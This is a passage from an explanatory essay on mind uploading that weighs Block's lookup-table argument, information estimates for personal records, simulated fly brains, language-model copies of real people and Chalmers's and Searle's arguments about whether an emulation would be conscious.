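6. So the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. Eyes and ears have limited precision, so a person can distinguish only a finite number of sequences of sights and sounds in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence with a suitable movement for each, and a robot that followed the list would behave like a person in every situation.

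Block considers the objection that he is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. People who learn this stop thinking Jones is a genius because they have discovered where the moves came from, not because they have changed what they mean by "genius". Another objection is that, by Block's reasoning, any computer's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block disagrees because a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children's intelligence is theirs and not their parents', whereas the lookup table does almost nothing.

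If the team had listed Ruth's replies instead of Aunt Bertha's, Ruth's daughter could talk to the machine for an hour and notice nothing wrong. The machine would still have no memories of Ruth's pupils, only sentences about them that other people had worked out she would say.

### Why nobody could build the table

One objection is that such a table would be too large to exist. Block himself calculates the number of possible conversations, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, hour-long conversations, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

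Block answers that the machine need only be imaginable to refute the behavioural view, because that view is about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to give sensible replies, an unintelligent thing with that capacity would be as impossible as a married bachelor. He also thinks a smaller machine might do. Its programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree, so that shared openings aren't repeated, and limit the vocabulary to 850 words. Real people also misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could use ELIZA's tricks. He accepts that these savings only delay the explosion in size.

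Daniel Dennett, a philosopher more sympathetic to the behavioural view, suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block replies that Dennett has conceded the point, since this definition puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He adds that the condition is unclear. If the system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of Block's table might qualify, and if it must avoid that growth altogether, human beings might not qualify.

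Block seems to have won the argument about definitions, but a different argument matters more to someone commissioning a copy.

Nobody can build the table, so any real machine that holds up through long and unrestricted conversation must generate its replies from something far more compact. It can do this only by exploiting regularities in the language, in people generally and in Ruth. Today's language models do this. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up less than 10¹⁴ bits, so it cannot be a stored list of conversations. Passing a hard enough test is therefore good evidence that a machine is doing more than lookup, but much weaker evidence that its process is like the one in Ruth's brain or involves any experience.

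Block doubted that lookup tables could think. He suspected that a computer that predicted someone's behaviour by calculating the state of every neuron might not think either, though he admitted that he had only sketched an argument for this.

### How much of a person a written record could hold

The diary-trained language model described earlier is a feasible copy, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to do well on questions like those the diary covers and badly in unfamiliar situations. A friend may not notice when it fails. If it invents a seaside holiday in 1974, only someone who knows where Ruth spent that summer can catch the mistake.

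By a rough estimate, a written record holds far less information than a brain. Suppose Ruth left ten million words, enough to fill a hundred long books and far more than most people ever write. English carries perhaps ten bits of information per word, a generous estimate that allows for its predictability, so her record holds about 10⁸ bits. The roadmap's estimate for a brain model at detail level 4 is 8,000 terabytes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits.

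| What is counted | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Ten million written words | 10⁸ |
| What a person learns and remembers in a lifetime (Landauer's estimate) | somewhat over 10⁹ |
| Everything a person does in seventy years, at 10 bits per waking second | 10¹⁰ |
| A brain model at detail level 4 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

The brain model is about 600 million times larger than Ruth's written record. A record of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so an enormous number of different settings of the model would fit every word she wrote. Her letters therefore cannot be used to recover the full state of her brain.

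The storage figure does not rule out a good behavioural copy, because it covers every synapse in the model, including details that are the same in everybody, change from minute to minute or never affect what Ruth does. A behavioural copy needs only the differences that affect behaviour. Two models could differ at billions of synapses and still behave alike to within the noise floor.

An estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer suggests that these might be far fewer. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes or days later. The tests were sensitive enough to detect vague memories, and comparing the results with those of people who had never seen the material allowed for lucky guesses. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the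 time spent studying and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

On that estimate, Ruth's ten million words contain only ten to twenty times less information than her memory. But they may leave out much of what she remembers. She could have written them all about her garden, and even a varied diary repeats itself and omits whatever its writer found too dull or painful to mention. Landauer's figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten and, as Merkle points out, excludes skills such as riding a bicycle. Tests of recall also don't measure how someone weighs up a decision or what makes her angry, and a copy needs those as well.

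Recording everything a person does would help, which is the idea behind lo-fi uploading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about 10⁹. Seventy years of behaviour, at 16 waking hours a day, comes to about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, more than Landauer's figure for memory. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement. If they are right, the record would hold even more, so its size is not an obstacle either way. The harder problem is that some of what Ruth knows and feels may never have affected anything she did, and no recording of her behaviour would contain it.

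### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Experiments on simulated flies have tested how much lifelike behaviour reveals about the system that produces it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) describe the worm-driven fly mentioned earlier, which they deliberately made absurd.

The worm's connectome has 302 neurons. The team set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and left it untrained. The simulated fly body had 148 sensors reporting the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random, untrained connections, ignoring what each neuron does in a real worm, so a neuron that detects chemicals might receive the angle of a knee. The team trained only an artificial neural network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's 42 leg actuators. This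 network learned by trial and error, with rewards for matching the movements of real flies.

A worm's neural network, connected to a trained output network, produced walking like a fly's, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They think a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, because the trained output network produced the walking.

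*The digital sphinx* did not test that last claim. One of the reviewers whose reports were published with it asked for a test in which the worm's wiring was shuffled or replaced with a random network. Two reviewers noted that worms wriggle rhythmically and that walking is rhythmic too. The worm's circuits may therefore have supplied a useful rhythm, which would make the model less meaningless than it looks. One of these two suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with a task such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team could have known that the model was useless if they had not built it to be. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly, the walking might have looked just as good, and they could not have told from the walking alone whether the brain model was right.

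### What the brain model did in Eon's fly

Eon Systems' virtual fly raises the same difficulty, since its brain model is an existing simulation based on the fly connectome. In the video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. A few output neurons drive the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 sets the forward speed, others start the antennal grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon Systems describes its selection as sparse.

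As the Carboncopies Foundation objected, the brain model only switches on the body's pre-trained routines. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord convert "forward" or "left" into steps, and Eon's model contains none of them. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The video also shows activity in the fly's visual system, but the company calls this "decorative" because it has little influence on the fly's behaviour.

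*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published soon after the video, argues that a three-line script would have produced much the same video: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. This is a fair criticism of the video as evidence, because a viewer can't tell the difference between such a script and the brain model. But the model did carry signals from the taste and touch neurons through the fly's real wiring to the neurons that select feeding and grooming, which a script would not have done.

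Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The company's chief executive has defended the idea that uploading comes in degrees.

### Whether the right wiring makes a difference

A stricter test is to give different networks the same body and training, and see whether the fly's own wiring does better. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* with a controller called FlyGM, which passes signals along the connections of the whole fly brain. The strength of each connection is fixed, based on its synapse count and whether it excites or inhibits. They trained the rest of the controller, including settings for each neuron, first to imitate an existing walking program and then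 by trial and error.

They compared it with a network in which they had shuffled the fly's connections but kept the number at each neuron the same, with a completely random network, and with an ordinary layered network common in AI. The table gives the simulated fly's average heading error, in degrees, when it walked at 3 centimetres a second.

| Controller | Walking straight | Sharpest turns |
|---|---|---|
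| Fly wiring with connection strengths | 5.57 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 5.90 | 11.00 |
| Shuffled wiring, all connections equal | 7.77 | 13.55 |
| Random wiring, all connections equal | 11.33 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 7.18 | 13.90 |

The real wiring did beat random wiring, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. Jin and colleagues gave connection strengths to the fly network but not to the shuffled and random ones. When all connections are equally strong, which is the fairer comparison, the fly wiring's lead over the shuffled wiring in the sharpest turns falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6. That is still a clear lead, and the fly wiring was also ahead in straight walking.

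The results give the behavioural view mixed support. A network with shuffled wiring could walk in a straight line with an error only about two degrees larger than that of the network with the fly's wiring, so ordinary walking is weak evidence of what is inside. The networks differed much more on sharp turns. A behavioural test can therefore reveal something about the mechanism if it is difficult enough and scored precisely. Examining the networks' internal activity revealed more. Sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity in the network with the fly's wiring, but hardly differed in the random network.

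FlyGM, like the sphinx, is not an emulation. Each of its neurons holds 32 learned numbers with no direct biological meaning, and the walking program it imitated was an ordinary artificial network.

### Language-model copies of real people

With human beings, researchers have mostly tested whether a language model can answer questions as a particular person would. An early attempt resembled the test by friends. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, trained GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, who had tried to defend the behavioural view against Block. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked experts on his work to pick out his answer to each question from among four of the model's. The experts were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. On two of the questions,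 they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so repeating the test with a current model would probably fool more experts.

The best-known large study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, mostly about their lives and opinions. The team then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 81 per cent of the time. The copies matched their answers about 69 per cent of the time, which is 85 per cent as often as the participants matched themselves. Comparing the two rates is a sensible way to score a copy, because people's own answers vary from one survey to the next.

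The interviews contributed less to the score than they seem to. When the model received only basic facts such as age, sex and political leaning, it still reached 71 per cent on the same scale. If Ruth had taken part, most of what the model got right about her would also have been right about any woman of her age and politics. The copies were also worse at predicting how people would behave in economic games, such as how much money they would share with a stranger.

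In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built copies of people from their answers to more than 500 questions and tested the copies in 19 new studies. The copies' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but generic characters based only on demographic facts were about as accurate. The correlation between the copies' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a perfect copy would fall short of 1, since people are not entirely consistent. Detailed personal information did raise the correlation, so the copies captured a little of what was individual about each person.

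Because people agree about many things, a copy can have high overall accuracy without capturing how one person differs from another. A copy that always gives the most common answer will be right most of the time, but it will make everyone sound the same. Anyone who wants to know whether a copy is Ruth, and not just a plausible retired schoolteacher, needs to look at the questions on which she differs from other retired schoolteachers, because mistakes on those questions have little effect on overall accuracy.

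These copies were built from very little data. A two-hour interview yields several thousand words, more than a thousand times fewer than the ten million estimated earlier, and a model with a lifetime of letters and recordings could do much better. Questionnaires also cover only a narrow kind of behaviour, what people say about themselves on one day, and both studies compared the copies with people who had hardly changed since supplying the data. A copy of Ruth would have to keep matching her as she changed over the years, through bereavements and arguments that her letters never mention. The letters record many of her changes of mind, but much less of what in her caused them.

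## The view that copying the brain's working organisation is enough

Functionalism is the theory that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. On this view, Block's lookup table has no mind because nothing in it works the way a brain does. A silicon copy of Ruth's brain would have a mind if its parts affected one another as her neurons do.

The philosopher David Chalmers defines functional organisation precisely in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). A functional organisation consists of a system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the states of all the components. It also includes the rules by which the outputs depend on those states. This leaves out what the components are made of, so a brain and a computer have the same organisation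 if both can be divided into parts that fit the same description. Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation in nearly the same way, as a model that follows the brain's update rule with different labels for the states.

Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance. Under this principle, if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation "at a fine enough grain" has exactly the same kind of experience, as long as the two are in corresponding states. Ruth asleep and her copy awake would not be in corresponding states. He means the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that people can imagine a copy of Ruth that feels nothing, but argues that no such copy could exist in the actual world.

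The principle has strange consequences. Block pointed out that the people of China could in theory organise themselves like the neurons of a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that the whole population would then have a mind. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about water pipes. Chalmers answered that a mass of 10¹¹ neurons is conscious, even though that seems just as bizarre.

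### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers's first argument assumes that his principle is false and draws out a consequence that is hard to believe. Applied to Ruth, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy with exactly the same functional organisation as Ruth's brain could feel nothing.
2. Surgeons could then replace her neurons one by one with chips, each doing just what the neuron did, until her brain was like the copy. Her organisation would stay the same throughout, so she would go on talking and behaving as before.
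3. Somewhere along the way her experience would have to disappear, either suddenly or by degrees.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, a single chip would make the difference between rich experience and none, and a surgeon could turn her experience on and off by swapping one cell. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
5. If it disappeared by degrees, there would be a stage at which Ruth still had some experience, but much less than before. She would see a dull pink and call it bright red, or complain of a throbbing headache when she felt only a twinge. She would be rational and attentive, and wrong about almost everything she was experiencing.
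6. That is also hard to believe, because rational people who are paying attention are generally right about such things.
7. So her experience probably would not disappear at all, and the silicon copy would feel what she feels.

In Searle's version of the operation, the patient realises that she is going blind as chips replace her neurons. She wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. She knows what she is experiencing but cannot report it. Chalmers replies that no part of her brain could be having these horrified thoughts. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported ordinary thoughts, and Searle could hardly attribute the new thoughts to the chips.

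Another objection is based on real patients who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Ruth's would work as well as ever. He also denies that he is relying on the old trick of arguing that one grain never makes the difference between a heap and no heap. He accepts that there could be a continuum between full experience and none, but objects to what the middle would be like.

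Neurons may do something that no computer can calculate, in which case no chip could do a neuron's job. Chalmers sees little evidence for this and says it would not refute his principle, which applies only to systems with the same organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could hold even if only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case, the principle would give no reason to expect a computer emulation to be conscious.

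### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open whether the copy's experiences are the same as Ruth's. The copy might see blue where she sees red. At the stages in between, she would see shades of purple, and she would not be badly wrong about anything, since her experiences would be as vivid and varied as she believed. Chalmers gives a second argument to address this possibility.

Suppose that as the chips replace Ruth's neurons, red gradually turns into blue for her. If we compare her brain at every tenth of the way, two neighbouring stages must look noticeably different to her, because ten unnoticeable steps cannot lead from red to blue. Those two stages differ only in one circuit, at most a tenth of the brain, which is made of neurons in one stage and silicon in the other. Now suppose a surgeon installs the silicon circuit in Ruth's head as a backup, with a switch to choose which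 circuit drives the rest of her brain. Each time he flips the switch, the apple in front of her changes from red to blue or back again. But the two circuits do the same job, so nothing else in her brain responds to the change, and Ruth notices nothing. Chalmers finds this even less believable than her experience fading.

Chalmers admits that the argument has gaps. It does not rule out a change of colour too small for anyone to notice. It also fails if the circuit is too large, because switching half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier red to compare with the blue. Nor does it cover a circuit that runs much faster or slower than neurons, because such a circuit could not take their place in a living brain. This last gap matters in practice because early emulations would probably run slowly, but Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone could change what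 red looks like.

Chalmers also says that the experiment would be pointless because we already know the subject would report no change. But Ruth would report no change even if her colours did dance, so her report could not settle the question. Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person cannot be badly wrong about her own experience. Someone who thinks the material matters would point out that all the evidence for this comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Chalmers's best answer is that the molecules in our neurons change all the time. If such details could alter experience without altering function, our own colours might be dancing now without our noticing.

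He argues only that the principle is plausible, not that it is proven, and his arguments for that are strong. People who think that only living tissue can be conscious still reject the principle. So do supporters of integrated information theory, who think that consciousness depends on the physical causes inside the hardware and not on the program it runs.

### How fine the organisation has to be

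The principle concerns experience, which is only part of what people want from an emulation. A copy with exactly Ruth's organisation would also have her dispositions, so it would care about the same things and respond to new events as she would. Whether it would be Ruth is a separate question. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that a perfect twin would share his organisation without being him.

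One could describe a brain as two interacting hemispheres, 86 billion neurons or a vast number of molecules. Chalmers says that the relevant level of organisation is one fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He thinks that the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be too.

Taken literally, this condition is too weak. We could sort all the possible states of Ruth's brain into groups, putting two states together if she would respond to anything that could happen next in the same way from either. We could then describe her brain as a single component with one state for each group. This description determines her behaviour completely, but it also fits anything else that would always behave as she would, including an ideal lookup table. If this counted as her organisation, functionalism would be no different from the view that behaviour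 is enough.

Chalmers clearly means a finer level of organisation, since his arguments need many small parts that surgeons can replace one at a time. So the requirement to match behaviour cannot set the level, and he gives no other rule for choosing it.

### When every part is slightly wrong

*Mind Uploading* describes a tiny device that takes over from a neuron once it can simulate the neuron "well enough". A few pages later, its argument that consciousness would survive assumes that each new part works perfectly, but real technology could only ever produce parts that work well enough. Chalmers says that the principle of organisational invariance "does not even come into play" for a silicon system that fails to duplicate the original organisation, so strictly speaking it has no bearing on any lossy emulation.

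The argument probably still holds if the emulation's errors are smaller than a neuron's own noise. Ruth would still make the kinds of judgement she might have made anyway, and it would still be hard to believe that nearly all of them were wrong.

Larger errors remove the absurdity the argument depends on. Chalmers notes that experience fades every night as people fall asleep, and that nobody finds this puzzling because their abilities fade too. A drowsy person does not insist that she is wide awake. If the chips made Ruth worse at telling colours apart, the argument would give no reason to think her experience of colour wasn't fading too, and she might be able to report the change.

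Errors that are negligible in each part may add up to a significant one. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs and each is wrong by 1 per cent. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total grows with the square root of the number of inputs, to about 100 × 1 per cent, or one input's worth. If every input is 1 per cent too strong, nothing cancels, and the total is 100 inputs' worth. The redundancy that Koene described, with many cells carrying the same message, protects a brain against independent errors but not against errors that all the cells share.

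Learning creates a further problem because its effects accumulate. If Ruth's synapses strengthened slightly too readily after a reward, she might seem normal for a week but have different priorities ten years later. She could be conscious the whole time, so the error might change her values without weakening her claim to have a human mind.

### A trained network in place of a neuron

A trained artificial network could replace a neuron without resembling it inside. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how large such a network would have to be. They started with the simplest kind of model neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit could imitate. They then used a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex, with its full tree of branches and 12 kinds of ion channel. They fed it random inputs and trained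 networks to predict its output to the millisecond.

Beniaguev and colleagues found that only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted the simulated cell's firing well. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network assigned a higher spike probability to the first 99.1 per cent of the time. It also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation. Most of the cell's complexity came from its NMDA receptors, which let neighbouring synapses amplify one another. Without them, one hidden layer was enough. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), adds that the network's predictions were also good for inputs quite unlike those it was trained on.

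This is encouraging for functionalists because it suggests that a compact substitute could do a neuron's job. But Beniaguev and colleagues fitted a simulated neuron rather than a living one, and the 99.1 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent would add about two false spikes for each real one.

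Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, show how errors can build up. Their network predicted the voltage of a similar simulated cell from its recent inputs and voltages. When they gave it the correct voltage at every step, its predictions were almost perfect (correlation 0.999). When it worked from its own predictions, only about 68 per cent of its spikes matched the cell's, and it missed about a third of the cell's spikes. It did better with a much simpler model neuron, showing no drift over 25 seconds. Because the network was compared with a simulation, the results do not show how its errors compare with a living neuron's noise floor. In a brain, though, a neuron's output eventually affects its own input, so small errors could feed back repeatedly.

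Many simulated neurons would probably also share the same errors. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters. Giving each of Ruth's 86 billion neurons its own network would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ parameters, so a builder would be tempted to use one network for every cell of the same type, adjusting only the strengths of its inputs. Any bias in that network would then appear in millions of cells.

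### From one neuron to the whole brain

Suppose that engineers overcome these problems and replace Ruth's whole visual cortex with one trained network. The network sends the right signals to the rest of her brain, but its internal workings are nothing like the original's. Chalmers's first argument seems to apply here just as well as it did to a single neuron. Ruth's memory, judgement and speech are untouched, so if she no longer saw colours, she would be a rational person who was completely wrong about what she saw. *Mind Uploading* allows surgeons to replace entire brain areas.

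The engineers could go further. Starting with a separate network for each neuron, they could replace each pair of networks with one that does the job of both, and keep merging the results in pairs. After 37 rounds, a single network would do the work of all 86 billion neurons, and Ruth's behaviour would have stayed the same at every step. If her experience survived, it did not need her brain's organisation, and matching her behaviour was enough. If it did not survive, it must have faded or vanished while she went on talking normally, which the argument was meant to rule out.

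A functionalist can answer that Ruth's judgements would disappear along with her experience. Chalmers thinks that her beliefs about her experience consist in how her brain functions. Replacing neurons with exact chips preserves that functioning, so she still judges that the apple is bright red. Merging the parts may destroy that functioning, leaving a system that produces the sentence "the apple is bright red" without judging anything. In that case no rational person would hold massively false beliefs, so the loss of experience would not be absurd.

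Chalmers imagines replacing neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work. This person keeps a written record of the state of every original neuron, and the records still affect one another as the neurons did. In the engineers' version of the merger, by contrast, nothing has to correspond to the original neurons by the end.

The answer works best for the late stages, when the networks have taken over the parts of the brain that form judgements. It does not help much with the visual cortex. A functionalist who thinks colour experience depends on the detailed organisation of that region has to accept that Ruth could lose her colour experience without noticing.

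### Digital twins of brain activity

Several research groups are training networks to predict the activity of whole brain regions, or of the whole brain, and some call the results "digital twins". Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) uses the phrase for a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* puts the correlation between the model's predictions and a group's average response at about 0.4 on the cleanest data. The model predicts that average better than most members' own brain responses do. This is a real achievement, but a copy of Ruth would need to match her own responses rather than a group's average.

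In November 2026 Stanford University announced a larger effort. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, and notes that questions remain about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. In the first of ten campaigns, people will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. One scanner will measure blood oxygen and flow to locate activity to about a millimetre, and another will time it to the millisecond. The team will then train one model on data from many people and test it on conditions it has not seen.

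Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) is aimed at neuroscience and medicine, not uploading, but one of its hypotheses bears directly on functionalism. It proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, along with detailed behaviour, will represent brain activity more finely than the recordings themselves, at a resolution rivalling that of electrodes inside the brain. If so, researchers might recover some of the brain's organisation without cutting it up. But each cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of activity among them would produce the same scan.

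A network could predict a brain's activity perfectly without having the same organisation. Suppose that in Ruth's brain a sound activates area A, which then activates area B. A network could learn to predict each area's activity directly from the sound and be right every time. But silencing A would also silence B in Ruth's brain, but not in the network. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained only to recognise speech accounted for nearly all the predictable activity at some recording sites in squirrel monkeys. The networks had evidently developed some of the same features as the monkeys' brains, but this does not show that their parts affect one another in the same way.

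Neuroscientists disagree about how much such models can explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald that "you can't explain one black box with another black box" (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026). A replacement for part of a brain would have to respond correctly when the areas around it did something new, even if it explained nothing.

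### Where to draw the line

The example of areas A and B suggests how a functionalist could tell an acceptable substitute from a behavioural copy. Each part of the substitute should correspond to a part of the brain, and disturbing one part should change the others as it would in the brain. A language model trained on Ruth's letters fails this test because none of its parts corresponds to any part of her brain. A set of 86 billion trained networks, one for each neuron and connected as her neurons are, could pass if they also learned as her neurons do. The distinction is principled because Chalmers's definition of organisation already covers what each part would do in situations that never arise.

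But the test only works once someone has decided what the parts are. Neurons are an obvious choice, since they are separate cells that communicate mainly through synapses. But if the computation in one cortical neuron is as complex as that of a seven-layer network, it is odd to insist on preserving the connections between neurons while treating everything inside them as replaceable. A functionalist who instead treats the branches of each neuron as the parts will face the same question about the molecules in the branches.

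Scale separation might provide a less arbitrary answer. If the brain has it, a functionalist could say that the parts at the cut-off are the ones that count, without having to choose them on philosophical grounds. But an experiment that compares predictions cannot show whether that cut-off is also right for experience.

The functionalist could instead preserve only the parts that carry a person's thoughts, memories and perceptions, and allow any substitute for the rest. An artificial retina would then be acceptable however it worked, while a single network replacing the whole cortex might not be. This fits the reason for caring about organisation, but nobody yet knows which parts of the brain carry these things, or how finely their work is divided. Until someone does, a builder who merges neurons into larger blocks to save computing power will not be able to tell from the emulation's behaviour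 whether its experience has changed.

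## The view that a computer model of neurons leaves out what a mind needs

Critics of functionalism often say that a computer model of neurons leaves out something essential, but they can mean very different things by this.

Some critics think the model is too coarse, because the mind depends on molecules, metabolism or electric fields, which a more detailed emulation could include. Others think adding detail would not help, because a mind depends on what living tissue does and a computer only calculates. A third group thinks the hardware matters, so the same program might produce experience on one machine and none on another.

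Each claim has different consequences for someone building an emulation. If the model is too coarse, the builder needs to model the brain in finer detail. If minds depend on living tissue, no amount of detail is enough. If the hardware matters, the builder needs an unusual kind of computer, but might be able to run a fairly coarse model on it.

### Detail below the neuron

Drugs can calm people, excite them or put them to sleep, probably without changing any of the connections between their neurons. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, takes this as evidence that a connectome leaves out a good deal of the mind. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, and a connectome omits them. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. Mandelbaum suggests that functionalists would do best to become "subneural functionalists", who think the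 parts whose organisation matters are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller.

He thinks this would badly damage the case for emulation, whose attraction was that builders could copy a brain without collecting so much data. But he mainly criticises models built from the connectome alone. The roadmap includes neuromodulators at detail level 5, within the range that most participants in the 2007 workshop expected to need. His argument puts emulation out of reach only if the organisation that matters is close to the level of single molecules.

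The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), gives harder examples. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons, but it passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip that replaced a neuron would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to stop damaging by-products of metabolism from building up. Seth infers that silicon probably cannot do a neuron's job exactly, which would undermine the arguments in which Ruth's neurons are replaced one by one.

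Chalmers allows for this in his account of a perfect upload, which has a computational element for every subneural part that matters. A whole-brain model also has an easier task than a chip in a living brain, because it doesn't have to detect real nitric oxide, only track how much there would be at each point. A 1.2-litre brain contains about 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, so a grid with one point per cubic micrometre would have about as many points as the roadmap's estimate has compartments at detail level 5. The model has no real waste to clear either. It could use a few extra numbers per neuron to track how much waste would have built up, and therefore when the neuron would have fired.

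Seth also points out that digital computers can only approximate continuous or random processes. This matters less if the errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Electric fields are a more difficult case. Active neurons produce weak fields, which may affect when their neighbours fire. If that is all the fields do, a model can calculate the effect. But some theories hold that the brain's electromagnetic field is the physical basis of experience. A program could calculate the strength of that field everywhere in Ruth's brain without producing it, and the field around the computer's chips would be nothing like hers. So a more detailed emulation helps only if the added details matter because of their effect on neurons, and not if a mind needs the physical field itself.

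### Searle's argument from simulation

John Searle argued that no program is enough for a mind. In his best-known thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back sensible answers without understanding a word. A computer also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

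Some critics suggested that the program might instead reproduce the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which would make it a whole-brain emulation. Searle replied by imagining that the man in the room opens and closes valves in a vast system of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse, until the right answer comes out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, they copied the pattern of the brain's activity but lacked its power to cause mental states, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. He allowed that materials other than neurons might have this power, but held that no material would get it just by running the right program.

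The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and nobody expects a single neuron in Ruth's head to understand English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand. But a man who could memorise the state of 100 trillion synapses would be so unlike anyone we know that our intuitions about what he understands are weak evidence.

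The comparison with fire is not decisive either. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness depends on the material, but anything organised in the right way is a computer. The comparison supports Searle only if consciousness also depends on the material, which is the point in dispute.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious must say what it lacks. They agree with Searle that an observer's interpretation cannot make a machine conscious. A climate model, for example, represents a storm only because people read its numbers as pressures and temperatures. But a computer running an emulation also has physical states that cause one another. If these have the organisation that consciousness depends on, it makes no difference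 that people call the process a simulation. Kanai and Ma accept that consciousness might depend on some chemical or electrical property that a digital emulation lacks.

### Functions that are not computations

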